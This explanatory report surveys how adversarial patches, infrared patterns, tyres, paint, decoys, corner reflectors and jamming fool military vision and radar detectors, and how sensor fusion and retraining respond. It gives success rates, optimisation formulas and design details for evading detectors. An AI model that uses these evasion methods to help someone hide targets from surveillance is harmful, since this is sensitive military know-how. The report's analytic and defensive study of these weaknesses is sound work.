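The strips on the ground were more effective than the roof sheet in the digital test, lowering scores by 81% compared with 71%. The roof sheet was more effective outdoors, where it lowered the score for the white car standing in sunlight on the side street by 71%, compared with 25% for the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disrupt the exact alignment that patterns around a car need, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. Their physical results are the ones Du and colleagues had already published, not the results of a second field trial.

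Optimising patches for bad weather brought no clear benefit. Du and colleagues found that patches optimised with synthetic rain, fog and snow worked less well than patches optimised without them, even on images with weather effects added. In all six of Woo and Lee's comparisons, patches optimised without weather effects lowered objectness scores more, but patches optimised with them lowered mAP more. Bad weather can hide cars even without a patch. In their digital test, it reduced the detector's mAP on unpatched images from 56% to 34%.

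Patterns are harder to design for clothing than for a flat roof because clothing folds and the wearer moves. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed patterns for a shirt and trousers in military colours, printed them and filmed the wearer from a drone. In the digital tests, the pattern hid the person from Faster R-CNN in 93% of cases, compared with 59% without training at several scales. The simulated camera was only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so the training prepared the pattern for a low, distant drone and not for one directly overhead.

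### Infrared patterns

Infrared cameras record heat, so ink that looks striking in daylight may not show up at all. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, got around this by using the fact that colours absorb different amounts of sunlight. Several of them work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. They estimate a surface's temperature as:

T = (αG / εσ + T₀⁴)^(1/4)

Here α is the share of sunlight the surface absorbs, G is the strength of the sunlight, T₀ is the air temperature, ε is the emissivity (how readily the surface radiates heat), and σ is a physical constant. Black absorbs about 90% of sunlight and white about 20%, so a printed pattern warms unevenly and produces a second pattern in infrared. Long and colleagues photographed printed colour samples with visible-light and infrared cameras and trained a small network to predict the infrared brightness of each colour.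 They could then optimise one patch for both cameras.

In digital tests on four datasets, the patches hid 58% to 75% of the vehicles that the detectors had found without them. For outdoor tests, Long and colleagues put a foam board 1.2 metres square on car roofs and filmed it with drones. They report that the patches worked from 10 metres to 90 or 100 metres, as long as the vehicle's heading was within about 50 or 60 degrees of the camera.

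These outdoor results are weaker evidence than the digital ones. Long and colleagues describe their physical evaluation as qualitative. They report "real world" success rates of 71.5% in visible light and 75.6% in infrared, but not the number of trials. Both figures also appear among their digital results for one detector, so they may not come from the flights. The method also depends on sunlight, so it would probably stop working in infrared after dark, when infrared cameras are most useful.

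Outdoor conditions also disturb heat patterns in ways that don't affect printed ink. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes patterns losing their sharp edges and drifting in temperature, and proposes panels that change their emissivity electrically to suit the scene. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) uses smooth, cold shapes instead of fine detail. It reports a 92.59% success rate in physical tests, the highest in this group of studies, but the tests were against pedestrian detectors and so are weak evidence about vehicles seen from the air.

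### Why the results differ

| Study | Pattern | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Printed patches on or near a Jeep | Drone video from 0–120 m, 1,080-pixel resolution | Near-total success in digital tests; no effect outdoors above about 30 m |
| Adhikari and colleagues | Digital patch covering 4% of the aircraft's box | Satellite and Google Earth images, 1,024-pixel squares | Average precision of 5.6%, against 52.3% with noise |
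| Du and colleagues | Paper on or around a car | Video from 40 m and 60 m, 25 frames a second | Average score 25–80% lower |
| Long and colleagues | Foam board, 1.2 m square, on a car roof | Visible and infrared drone video from 10–100 m | 58–75% of vehicles hidden in digital tests; outdoor rate uncertain |

The last column contains four different measures, and only the figure for Long and colleagues is a share of vehicles hidden. The heights aren't directly comparable either, because two cameras at 60 metres can give the detector very different amounts of detail, depending on the lens and how much the software shrinks each frame before detection.

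Du and colleagues also tailored their side-street patches to the scene more closely than RAND did. They optimised them on 780 photographs of that same street, taken from the same height, while RAND's patches had to work over a wide range of heights and in two kinds of terrain. An army that expects a particular type of drone over a fixed site could prepare as Du and colleagues did, but a convoy usually couldn't.

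An attack's success also depends on how much the attacker knows about the detector. Zhang and colleagues and Du and colleagues both gave the attacker full access to it. When Long and colleagues computed a patch on one version of YOLO and tested it on a newer one, the success rate in digital tests fell from 67% to 49%. Practical limits on the pattern's design also reduce success. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that unrestricted patterns were highly effective against vehicle detectors, while patterns that would be easier to apply to a real vehicle were less effective.

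Selective reporting may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many published attacks but could not reproduce some others, and they suspected that researchers had picked the best examples.

These trials suggest that a printed patch could hide a parked vehicle from a low-flying drone if the attacker knows which detector the drone uses. They offer little evidence that a patch could hide a vehicle from satellites, because a roof-sized patch covers too few pixels in a satellite image. It is still unclear whether a patch could hide a large parked aircraft from satellites, because none of these studies photographed a printed patch from orbit.

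## Paint, tyres and decoys in current wars

During the war in Ukraine, Russian forces have put tyres on bombers, dark paint on warships and stripes on trucks, apparently to confuse machine vision. Any crew can do this with old tyres or paint, whereas computing an adversarial patch requires expertise and a model to attack. Photographs clearly show these alterations, but the purpose is less certain because most explanations come from outside observers. There is very little evidence about whether any of the alterations worked.

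### Stored images and trained detectors

Some weapons have a seeker, a camera with matching software, that compares the scene with a stored image of the target. The land-attack version of Ukraine's Neptune missile flies to a set location by GPS, then uses an infrared camera to search for the object shown in a preloaded image, as a Ukrainian official explained in The War Zone's 2023 article *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*. Missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match.

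In a simplified example, a missile's stored image of a bomber has 100 squares, each bright or dark. The match score is the number of squares that agree with the seeker's view minus the number that differ, divided by 100. The bare bomber scores 1.0. Tyres that change 20 squares leave 80 that agree and 20 that differ, so the score falls to 0.6, and the missile aborts if it requires at least 0.7. A bomber's outline painted on concrete raises the score where there is no aircraft. Real seekers make more elaborate comparisons, but they still depend on the target resembling the stored image.

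A trained detector can find aircraft that were not in its training data, in places nobody specified. But if no training image showed tyres on a wing, a bomber covered in them is a case of distribution shift, and the detector's confidence score may fall below the cut-off.

Planners may need only one recent image of the target to update a seeker, although that image will match less well if the crew rearranges the tyres. Updating a detector usually requires many new labelled images and another round of training.

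### Tyres on Russian bombers

The War Zone noticed odd coverings on Russian bombers in late August 2023. Sharper satellite images soon showed tyres on at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles (480 km) from the Ukrainian border. By October 2024 crews at the Olenya base in the Arctic were placing up to 20 tyres on each wing of their Tu-95MS aircraft, according to DroneXL (2024), which cites the Barents Observer.

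Observers first thought the tyres were armour. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite imagery suggests Russia tries to protect its aircraft with car tires* (2023) quotes a military blogger who described them as protection from drones. Others thought they might hide the aircraft's heat. A drone manufacturer quoted by Tyre News thought this possible, but said infrared cameras would still detect the bombers.

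The War Zone argued, mainly from the timing, that the tyres were meant to defeat image-matching missiles. Ukraine first used the land-attack Neptune on 23 August 2023, and the tyres appeared within days, whereas earlier attacks on Engels-2 by crude drones had prompted nothing similar. But the Neptune's claimed range of about 400 km was too short to reach the base without modifications, and Ukraine's allies did not allow it to fire their Storm Shadow missiles into Russia. If the argument was right, the crews were preparing for missiles that could not yet reach them.

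In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion that with tyres on an aircraft's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called this a "classic unclassified example", according to the transcript in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). The same day, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported her remark as official confirmation of the publication's theory.

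Moore's remark is reasonable evidence for a narrower claim, that tyres can confuse some of the trained models that search overhead imagery. She was well placed to know how such models perform, though she gave no figures. She was not discussing missiles that match a stored picture, and in that passage she mentioned neither Russia nor its intentions.

### What the June 2025 strikes show

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with small drones smuggled into Russia and launched from containers on trucks. The defence intelligence company Janes compared video of the attack with satellite images from before and after in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). It counted 12 aircraft destroyed, including seven Tu-95MS bombers, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The SBU claimed 41 aircraft in all.

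Many of the targets had tyres on them. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) describes tyres on the wings of aircraft at Olenya. At another base, drones landed on the radar domes of two A-50 surveillance planes, one covered with tyres and the other with what looked like sandbags. Ukraine's air force spokesman said neither the tyres nor the aircraft silhouettes painted on the ground had saved the planes (Vialko, *Painted planes and tires couldn't save Russia's bombers*).

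The strikes are a poor test of whether tyres confuse software, because people probably aimed most of the drones. Janes judges that pilots took manual control near the target, over the mobile network, and a pilot who sees a bomber on a screen will recognise it with or without tyres. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a preplanned route. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, the SBU had trained the AI on old bombers at an aviation museum in Poltava. To judge the effect of the tyres, one would need to know how many drones flew without a pilot and how often those drones hit covered and bare aircraft.

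The attack did not test The War Zone's theory either, since it involved no image-matching missiles. It does show that tyres offer little protection against a drone with a human pilot. Crews also have to remove the tyres before every flight and put them back afterwards, and burning tyres could destroy an aircraft that a small drone had only damaged.

### Dark paint on Black Sea ships

In June 2023 satellite images showed the Russian frigate Admiral Essen with its bow and stern painted dark, according to Naval News' *Russian Navy Attempts To Disguise Its Most Powerful Warship In Black Sea*. Within weeks at least three more ships had similar paint, and all four carried Kalibr cruise missiles, according to Covert Shores' *Russian Navy’s New Deceptive Camouflage To Protect Kalibr-Armed Warships*. The dark ends make a ship look shorter, an effect the German navy also used on the battleship Bismarck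 in the Second World War.

Outsiders have only guessed at the paint's purpose. Naval News first suggested that it was meant to confuse the operators who steer Ukraine's explosive drone boats by camera. Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* put more emphasis on satellites. It argued that the paint would probably not fool an experienced analyst with enough time, but that software that identifies ships by length and shape might be more vulnerable. For example, such software might measure a 120-metre ship with 15 metres of dark paint at each end as 90 metres long. The War Zone thought that the paint suppressed infrared to defeat Storm Shadow's seeker.

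Video of a Ukrainian attack on the patrol ship Sergei Kotov in March 2024 weakens the infrared explanation. The ship's black bow and stern are clearly visible in footage taken with an ordinary camera from a nearby merchant ship, but the paint is not noticeable in the drone boats' infrared video. Covert Shores' *Russian Navy's Deceptive Camouflage In Black Sea Not Effective Against Infrared* concludes that it is just black paint, probably meant to complicate the analysis of satellite images and to confuse drone pilots using low-light cameras. The paint did not prevent the boats from reaching the ship, but the attack doesn't show how the paint affects software that searches satellite photographs.

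Paint makes little difference to radar. Satim, an imagery company, told Naval News that its software could identify classes of warship in radar satellite images with over 90% accuracy, and showed correct results for painted ships at Sevastopol. The accuracy figure is the company's own. By then the crew of the frigate Admiral Essen had apparently removed some or all of its paint, perhaps because the navy had doubts about it. The ship's later damage at Novorossiysk, reported in Kyiv Post's *Admiral Essen Kalibr Frigate Hit Again in Novorossiysk Attack*, therefore can't be used to judge the paint.

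### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian supply trucks painted in black-and-white or green-and-white patterns. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes a zebra design and a swirling, leaf-like one, both covering the wheels and tyres as well. By then, Ukraine had stepped up its drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

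The purpose of the stripes is better documented than that of the tyres or the ship paint, because Russians have described it. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026) quotes a military blogger who captioned one photograph "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones". Bloggers do not speak for the defence ministry, but the design supports the claim, because white stripes make a truck more conspicuous to people and would be an odd choice for hiding it from them.

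Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint causes a distribution shift. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, agreed that unfamiliar patterns would certainly affect a detector. He added that military detectors have to be narrow, since one trained on military buses should not also pick out school buses. Russian supply trucks share the roads with civilian traffic, so if Ukrainian developers made a detector accept trucks of any appearance, it would probably flag more civilian ones. But a narrow detector is easier to evade.

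A striped truck may be more likely to be mislabelled than to go unnoticed. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tested recognition of real military vehicles under branches, netting and multispectral camouflage, which is designed to work in several bands of light. Most of the vehicles remained clearly visible, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. However, the pictures were taken close up from the ground, and a truck seen from a drone at long range shows less detail. A wrong label could still save the truck if the drone's software reports only certain types of vehicle.

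How much the software matters depends on what the human operator does. The American-made Hornet drone, which Ukraine has used since spring 2026, reportedly lets an operator choose an object that AI may have flagged, and then flies into it. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. Under this arrangement, stripes could reduce the number of trucks the software flags, but they wouldn't protect a truck the operator had already noticed. Newdick adds that infrared cameras may not register the paint at all.

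Claims about results are so far unverified. Oddity Central's *Russia Uses WWI-Era Zebra Camouflage to Protect Its Vehicles* quotes a Ukrainian drone commander who says the paint will not stop his unit from burning trucks, but he has an obvious reason to say so and gives no figures.

Even good records might not show whether such paint works. British warships and merchant ships wore similar "dazzle" paint in the First World War, and the Admiralty compared them with plain ships in 1918. Submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47% of sailings and plain ships on 1.12%, which suggests that the paint made attacks more likely. But when torpedoes hit, 43% of the painted ships sank, compared with 54% of the plain ones, according to Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026). No comparable counts for Russian trucks seem to be public.

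### Repainting and retraining

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukrainian developers would have to retrain their model on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern, forcing them to retrain it again. The swirling design, which appeared soon after the zebra stripes, may already be such a change. Brave1's spokesman said both sides were adapting continuously.

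The outcome depends largely on which side adapts faster. Suppose an army changes its pattern every P days, and its opponent needs R days to notice the change, collect images, retrain the model and distribute it. If every new pattern works until the update arrives, the model is out of date for R/P of the time, up to 100%.

| New pattern every | Update takes | Share of time the model is out of date |
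|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 180 days | 100% |
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% |
| 30 days | 7 days | 23% |
| 180 days | 7 days | 4% |

The first row resembles a problem Moore described in 2024. She gave the example of a model that developers update only twice a year, while in the meantime the enemy starts covering things with tarpaulins or using different vehicles. If it takes six months to deal with tyres, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. At the same event, Gregory Allen of CSIS cited a colleague's view that Russian tactics in Ukraine changed every week.

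Central Command responded with a competition for tools that would let its own staff label new images and retrain a model with little or no programming. About 100 applicants entered, and the command chose five for a trial in October 2024, in which the users would have no help from the companies' engineers. Faster updates would help only if the users notice the new pattern.

The table overstates the benefit of repainting because it assumes that every vehicle changes at once. Moving tyres takes hours, but repainting thousands of trucks could take weeks, and the opponent can collect images of the first repainted trucks while crews are still painting the rest. Developers can also keep the old images in the training data, so a pattern that has stopped working can't easily be reused.

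A distinctive pattern can also make a vehicle easier to detect. Newdick notes that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Van Etten (2022) provides some experimental support in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, which found that computed patches were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles they were supposed to hide.

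Developers may also be able to prepare for patterns that don't exist yet by adding artificial paint schemes to their training images. They would then not need to collect thousands of photographs after each change. As Newdick says, it is unclear how hard it would be to cover an endless variety of patterns.

### Decoys as false positives

Tyres and stripes are meant to cause false negatives, and decoys false positives. At Engels-2 the Russians painted silhouettes of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac near the real ones. Army Recognition's *British Intel reveals Russian forces use decoy submarine silhouette* (2024) reports that in March 2024 Britain's defence ministry described a submarine silhouette next to a real submarine. A flat outline might raise the match score in a missile's seeker, but Militarnyi's *Russians draw outlines of submarines in the port of Novorossiysk* reports that such methods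 are considered ineffective against high-resolution and radar satellites.

The 2026 war in Iran produced a similar claim with much weaker evidence. On 4 March the Israeli military published infrared video of a strike on what it called an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. Social media users said the helicopter was a painting, because its rotor blades looked the same after the explosion. NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?* recounts that others replied that a painting could hardly produce the heat pattern and cool shadows in the video. SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* (2026) found no official confirmation of a decoy and traced a widely shared picture of painted aircraft to an AI image generator. Even if the helicopter was a painting, it is not known whether software or a person selected it as a target.

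Israel's best-documented deception in the Iran war targeted human observers. Before the first strikes, Israeli generals moved their cars from their usual spaces at military headquarters in case Iranian spotters were watching, according to NPR Illinois' *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026).

A decoy can be useful even if no weapon hits it, because analysts may spend time checking it. Suppose an area contains 20 launchers and 80 decoys, and a detector flags 90% of both, producing 18 alerts for launchers and 72 for decoys. At 10 minutes per alert, an analyst needs 15 hours to check them all, compared with three hours if there were no decoys. The detector finds the same share of launchers in both cases, but the decoys reduce its precision from 100% to 20%.

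The delay matters because launchers move. If they stay in place for three hours, one analyst can check 18 alerts in that time, and only three or four of these will be launchers if the order is random. The other 14 launchers can drive away before anyone looks at them, even though the software found them and the analyst made no mistakes. Five analysts could check all 90 alerts in time. Raising the detector's cut-off would not help if the decoys score as highly as the launchers.

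If the analysts can't tell decoys from launchers either, the force must attack all 90 objects to hit the 18 launchers, or choose targets at random and expect four out of five weapons to hit a decoy.

Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes the same two outcomes, a false picture or wasted attention, and calls both of them hypotheses. He served at a Ukrainian command post in Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. The deception he witnessed, a fake radio call that drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker, fooled people rather than machines. The best evidence that decoys use up an opponent's resources comes from air defence, where Russia sends cheap drones with radar reflectors alongside armed ones to draw expensive interceptors.

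Decoys also lose their effect as the opponent learns. Maurin notes that a system trained on confirmed examples will identify a decoy if its signature was among them. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would not be enough against advanced algorithms, as The War Zone reported. He wanted decoys that copy a real aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", the routine activity around it. An inflatable fighter that never moves and has no ground crew might pass as real in a single photograph, but probably not in a week of daily images.

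## Radar imagery and the combination of several sensors

Paint and printed patterns can mislead a camera because they change how a surface reflects visible light. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) illuminates the scene with its own microwaves, which have wavelengths of a few centimetres, and an ordinary coat of paint hardly affects how they reflect. An attacker therefore has to change the microwave energy that reaches the receiver, either by changing how the scene reflects the radar's pulses or by transmitting other signals.

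### How a radar image is formed

The aircraft or satellite sends out identical pulses as it flies and records their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. An object 5 km away returns an echo after about 33 millionths of a second.

Echoes from two objects at the same distance reach the radar at the same time, so the radar uses its own movement to separate them. As the radar flies past an object, its distance from the object changes slightly, which shifts the echo's phase (the point the wave has reached in its cycle). Objects at different places along the flight path produce different sequences of phase shifts. Software uses these sequences to add up the echoes from each place, producing an image as sharp as one from a very long antenna.

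Each pixel's brightness shows how much energy came back from that piece of ground. Vehicles usually look bright because they have smooth metal surfaces that meet at right angles. A corner reflector exaggerates this effect with three metal plates that send a pulse back the way it came. According to Zhang and colleagues at RAND, a reflector 1 foot (30 cm) wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, about the same as a metal sphere 25 metres across.

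### RAND's corner-reflector test

RAND used MSTAR, a US military collection of radar images from the 1990s that shows ten types of vehicle. Classifiers exceed 99% accuracy on the original images, which each show one centred vehicle. Zhang and colleagues used a harder version that places the vehicles in larger scenes, so a detector has to find them as well as identify them. They calculated the reflection from a 1-foot corner reflector and added it to the images.

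| Position of the reflectors | Detector's mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Random points in the scene | 57% |
| Centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide a vehicle. Retraining the detector removed nearly all of their effect, and the bright spots could prompt the defender to send a camera or have an analyst check the area. But the test of the retrained detector was easy, because the reflectors were again at the centre of each vehicle. The study gives no result for reflectors placed elsewhere, which an opponent could try.

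The study also concluded more broadly that, apart from digital tampering, AI does not appear to add a weakness to radar that an opponent would exploit in practice. The argument depends largely on a type of transmitter called a digital radio frequency memory, which records a radar's pulse and sends back an altered copy. The copy can put noise or false objects anywhere in the image. This could deceive analysts as well as software, so an opponent with such a device gains little by limiting itself to signals that confuse only a model.

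RAND did not test transmitters, which need very accurate tracking of the radar, and recommended studying them separately. It also did not test different image resolutions or larger reflectors, although Zhang and colleagues expected that a large enough reflector could hide a whole scene. A reflector's cross-section grows with the fourth power of its width, so one 2 feet wide would return 16 times as much energy as one 1 foot wide. The argument about transmitters also leaves out an advantage of attacking only the model. Analysts may not notice such an attack, whereas they can see heavy jamming.

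### Reflectors placed by calculation

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, calculated where to put reflectors to make a classifier fail. Earlier simulations had assumed that the attacker knew the direction from which the radar would look. This one averaged over many directions, much as Athalye and colleagues had done for the turtle:

maximise over Θ: average over v of J(f(Iᵥ + Rᵥ(Θ)), y)

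Θ is the position and orientation of every reflector, and v is a viewing direction. Iᵥ is the radar image of the vehicle from that direction, and Rᵥ is the image of the reflectors alone. f is the classifier, J is its loss, and y is the correct label. Adding the two images is a reasonable approximation because the processing that forms a radar image is linear.

The main test used four reflectors, each 30 cm wide and facing a different quarter of the horizon. The classifier was 99.6% accurate on clean MSTAR images. The table shows how many of the correctly labelled images it got wrong once the reflectors were added.

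| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the radar's direction | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| 3, placed by calculation | Nothing | 40.7% |
| 4, placed by calculation | Nothing | 69.1% |
| 8, placed by calculation | Nothing | 82.2% |
| 1, placed by calculation | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1, placed by calculation | Exactly | 99.2% |

The gap between 7.4% and 69.1% is evidence against RAND's broader conclusion. Four bright spots near a vehicle had little effect by themselves, so most of the effect came from a weakness in the model. Reflectors computed for this classifier also made another network, AlexNet, fail on 76.9% of images, although other networks failed less often.

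These percentages are for wrong labels, not for vehicles that went undetected. The 99.2% result is also for the image that the attacker used in the calculation. Lemeire and colleagues did not try the defence that worked for RAND, retraining the classifier on images with reflectors. Their simulation left out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. A crew would have to position each reflector precisely and realign them all after the vehicle moved. According to the paper, nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack on a real radar.

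MSTAR may distort the results. All its images of one vehicle type at a given elevation angle show the same scene, so a classifier can learn to recognise the ground around the vehicle. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) found that a classifier's attention was concentrated more on the background than on the target. Such a model could fail in a new place even without an attack, and reflectors that defeat it might not defeat a model that had learned the vehicle's shape.

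### Dimming a ship's echo

Reflectors add brightness to a radar image. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) describes an attack meant to remove it. The researchers computed a pattern and subtracted it from the pixels that showed a ship, which left fewer visible traces than pasting a patch over them. The detector's mAP fell from 97.9% to 37.2%, and the share of ships it missed rose from 4% to 41.3%. False alarms rose from about 4 to about 100 per 100 images.

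Zhang, Qin and Wang envisage a jammer that produces this dimming, but tested only the digital version, on 100 images. The physical version would be much harder because the jammer's signal has to arrive exactly out of step with the echo to cancel it. If the two signals are equally strong, an error of one-sixth of a wavelength (about 5 mm for a typical 3 cm radar) removes the benefit, and a larger error makes the ship brighter.

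### Interference over Crimea

Transmitters on the ground have spoiled real radar images. On 23 and 24 November 2023, images from Sentinel-1, a European Space Agency radar satellite, showed interference over Sevastopol. On the second day it covered the whole city and hid the ships in the harbour, according to Naval News' *Russia’s Powerful Invisible Defenses Around Sevastopol Rendered Visible*. Universe Magazine's *Strange electromagnetic interference was detected over Crimea* (2023) reports similar interference near Yevpatoria, also in Crimea.

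Naval News interpreted the interference as Russian jamming, but noted that the satellite might not have been the main target. ESA's Sentinel-1 managers did not consider it deliberate. They told Armada International, for its article *Deliberate Interference?*, that ground radars often contaminate the satellite's images, particularly during wars. The magazine suspected the 96L6, a radar that Russia uses with its S-400 air defence missiles, and knew of no Russian ground-based jammer that covers Sentinel-1's frequency.

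An air defence radar can do this by accident because a signal sent directly from the ground is much stronger than the tiny part of the satellite's own pulse that returns on the same frequency. The interference typically leaves a stripe about 250 km long and 5 km wide. According to an ESA presentation, the agency switched on a filter in March 2022 that checks a few noise measurements and then, if they look suspicious, examines the image pixel by pixel. The stripes over Crimea appeared despite the filter.

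The interference seems more likely to have been accidental, given how often similar stripes appear elsewhere. Bellingcat's *Radar Interference Tracker* includes examples from the United States, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and warns that some interference has sources other than military radars. In either case, the signals hid the harbour from people as well as software, as RAND expected transmitters to do. They also drew attention to Sevastopol. An imagery company told Naval News that radar satellites working at other frequencies did not seem to be affected.

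### Voting among sensors

Adding a second radar at another frequency can limit the damage from an attack. Adding a different kind of sensor may be better. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a printed patch on a target would not deceive a radar or a signals receiver. How much protection a second sensor gives depends on the rule for combining the sensors' reports.

A hypothetical system has three sensors, each of which misses 10% of targets independently of the others. Under majority voting, the system misses a target when at least two sensors miss it, so it misses 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of targets. If an opponent makes one sensor miss every target, the other two must both find a target for the system to detect it, and the system misses 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If the system instead accepts a report from any single sensor, it misses only 0.1² = 1% after the same attack.

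Accepting any report has a cost in false positives. Suppose each sensor also reports a target at 5% of empty sites.

| Reports needed | Targets missed, all sensors working | Targets missed, one sensor defeated | False positives at empty sites, all sensors working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 19% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 100% | 0.01% |

Across 10,000 empty sites, the any-one rule would produce about 1,430 false alarms and majority voting about 70. If an opponent could use decoys or false signals to make one sensor report a target everywhere, the any-one rule would trigger an alarm at every site, while majority voting would do so at about 10% of empty sites.

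The table assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, but some targets are hard for every sensor to detect. Suppose each sensor still misses 10% of targets overall, but all three miss the same 2%, perhaps because these are inside buildings, and their other errors are independent. The any-one rule then misses about 2% of targets even without an attack, 20 times as many as before.

### The 2018 Uber crash

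Zhang and colleagues used a fatal accident to show how a system with several sensors can fail without an attack. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The car carried a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It classified her first as a vehicle and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but it never correctly predicted her path.

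A design flaw made these changes of label dangerous. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It also assumed that any object it labelled "other" was standing still. RAND counted at least six changes of label in 5.6 seconds, so each label lasted 0.8 seconds or less on average. It is easy to predict that a person who has walked steadily across a road for five seconds will enter the car's lane, but a single recorded position gives neither speed nor direction.

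RAND says that two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, and that the camera did not detect her until two seconds before impact. On this reading, a case that is unusual for one sensor can be unusual for the others too, and a majority vote then fails. The crash is limited evidence for this, because the car detected an object in time and the larger failure was in how the software classified and tracked it. Zhang and colleagues also inferred that the system was trusting individual sensors instead of fusing their data, but KPBS (2019) quotes the NTSB report describing "a fusion" of the three.

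The crash also had causes other than the sensors. The system was designed not to apply emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable, and Uber had deactivated the car's factory-fitted automatic braking. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity if she had been watching the road.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim to the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. RAND recommends a similar design for military systems, in which software first matches each new detection to an object it is already following, whatever the current label, and then uses the object's history to classify it. Without this design, camouflage that only changes a truck's label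 from one frame to the next could repeatedly erase its track.

### One pattern against two cameras

RAND argued for combining sensors on the assumption that an attack works on only one kind of sensor. This was no longer true by 2025, when Long and colleagues designed a roof patch to fool both visible-light and infrared cameras. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a shirt and trousers that hide the wearer even from detectors that combine images from both kinds of camera.

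They divided the cloth into squares 25 mm wide. Each square carries either a printed colour, meant mainly to fool the ordinary camera, or thin aluminium film, which gives off little heat and so looks cold to a thermal camera. They computed the choice of colour or film for every square together with the colours themselves, using three-dimensional models of a clothed person so that the pattern would work from all sides.

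The tests covered detectors that combine the two images at the start, inside the network or after separate detection, as well as pairs of detectors that work independently. On average, the clothing hid the wearer in 99.6% of digital tests and 71.0% of physical ones. Zhu and colleagues counted a person as hidden if the detector's confidence was below 0.6, so some of these people would have been detected at a lower cut-off. The attacker had full access to the main detectors. The background images came from a street-level driving dataset, so the results provide little evidence about people seen from a high-flying drone.

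*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) targets the step that combines visible and infrared images. A fused detector relies on evidence for an object appearing in the same place in both. The attack shifts the infrared part of its pattern out of line with the visible part, which blends into the object. The method uses a model trained on paired photographs to predict the infrared image instead of simulating how heat reaches the camera, so a real surface might not produce the intended shift.

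Neither attack targeted lidar or SAR, which would probably be harder to defeat with the same material. Both kinds of camera record an object's surface, which cloth or foil can cover. Lidar measures the object's shape, and SAR responds to how its surfaces return microwaves. Measures against different sensors can also conflict, since a metal corner reflector that confuses a radar model is conspicuous in a camera image.

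An ordinary camera and a thermal camera should therefore not count as two independent votes. If one pattern defeated both cameras in the three-sensor example, majority voting would miss every target. The any-one rule would still find 90% of them with the remaining sensor.

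## Face, fingerprint and iris recognition

A biometric system distinguishes one person from many others by face, fingerprint, iris or another physical trait, whereas an object detector only has to tell a launcher from other kinds of object. Armed forces use biometric systems to check who may enter a base, look for wanted people at checkpoints and identify people in photographs. The software has become very accurate on good pictures, but an opponent can spoil the picture or attack the records the software compares it with.

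### Templates, scores and thresholds

During enrolment, a camera records a person's face, software finds and aligns it, and a neural network turns it into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. The system stores the template with a name or other details. When a camera later records someone, the software makes a new template and compares it with the stored one. The system reports a match if the resulting comparison score reaches a threshold. Fingerprint and iris systems work in much the same way, with templates based on the ridges of the finger or the texture of the iris.

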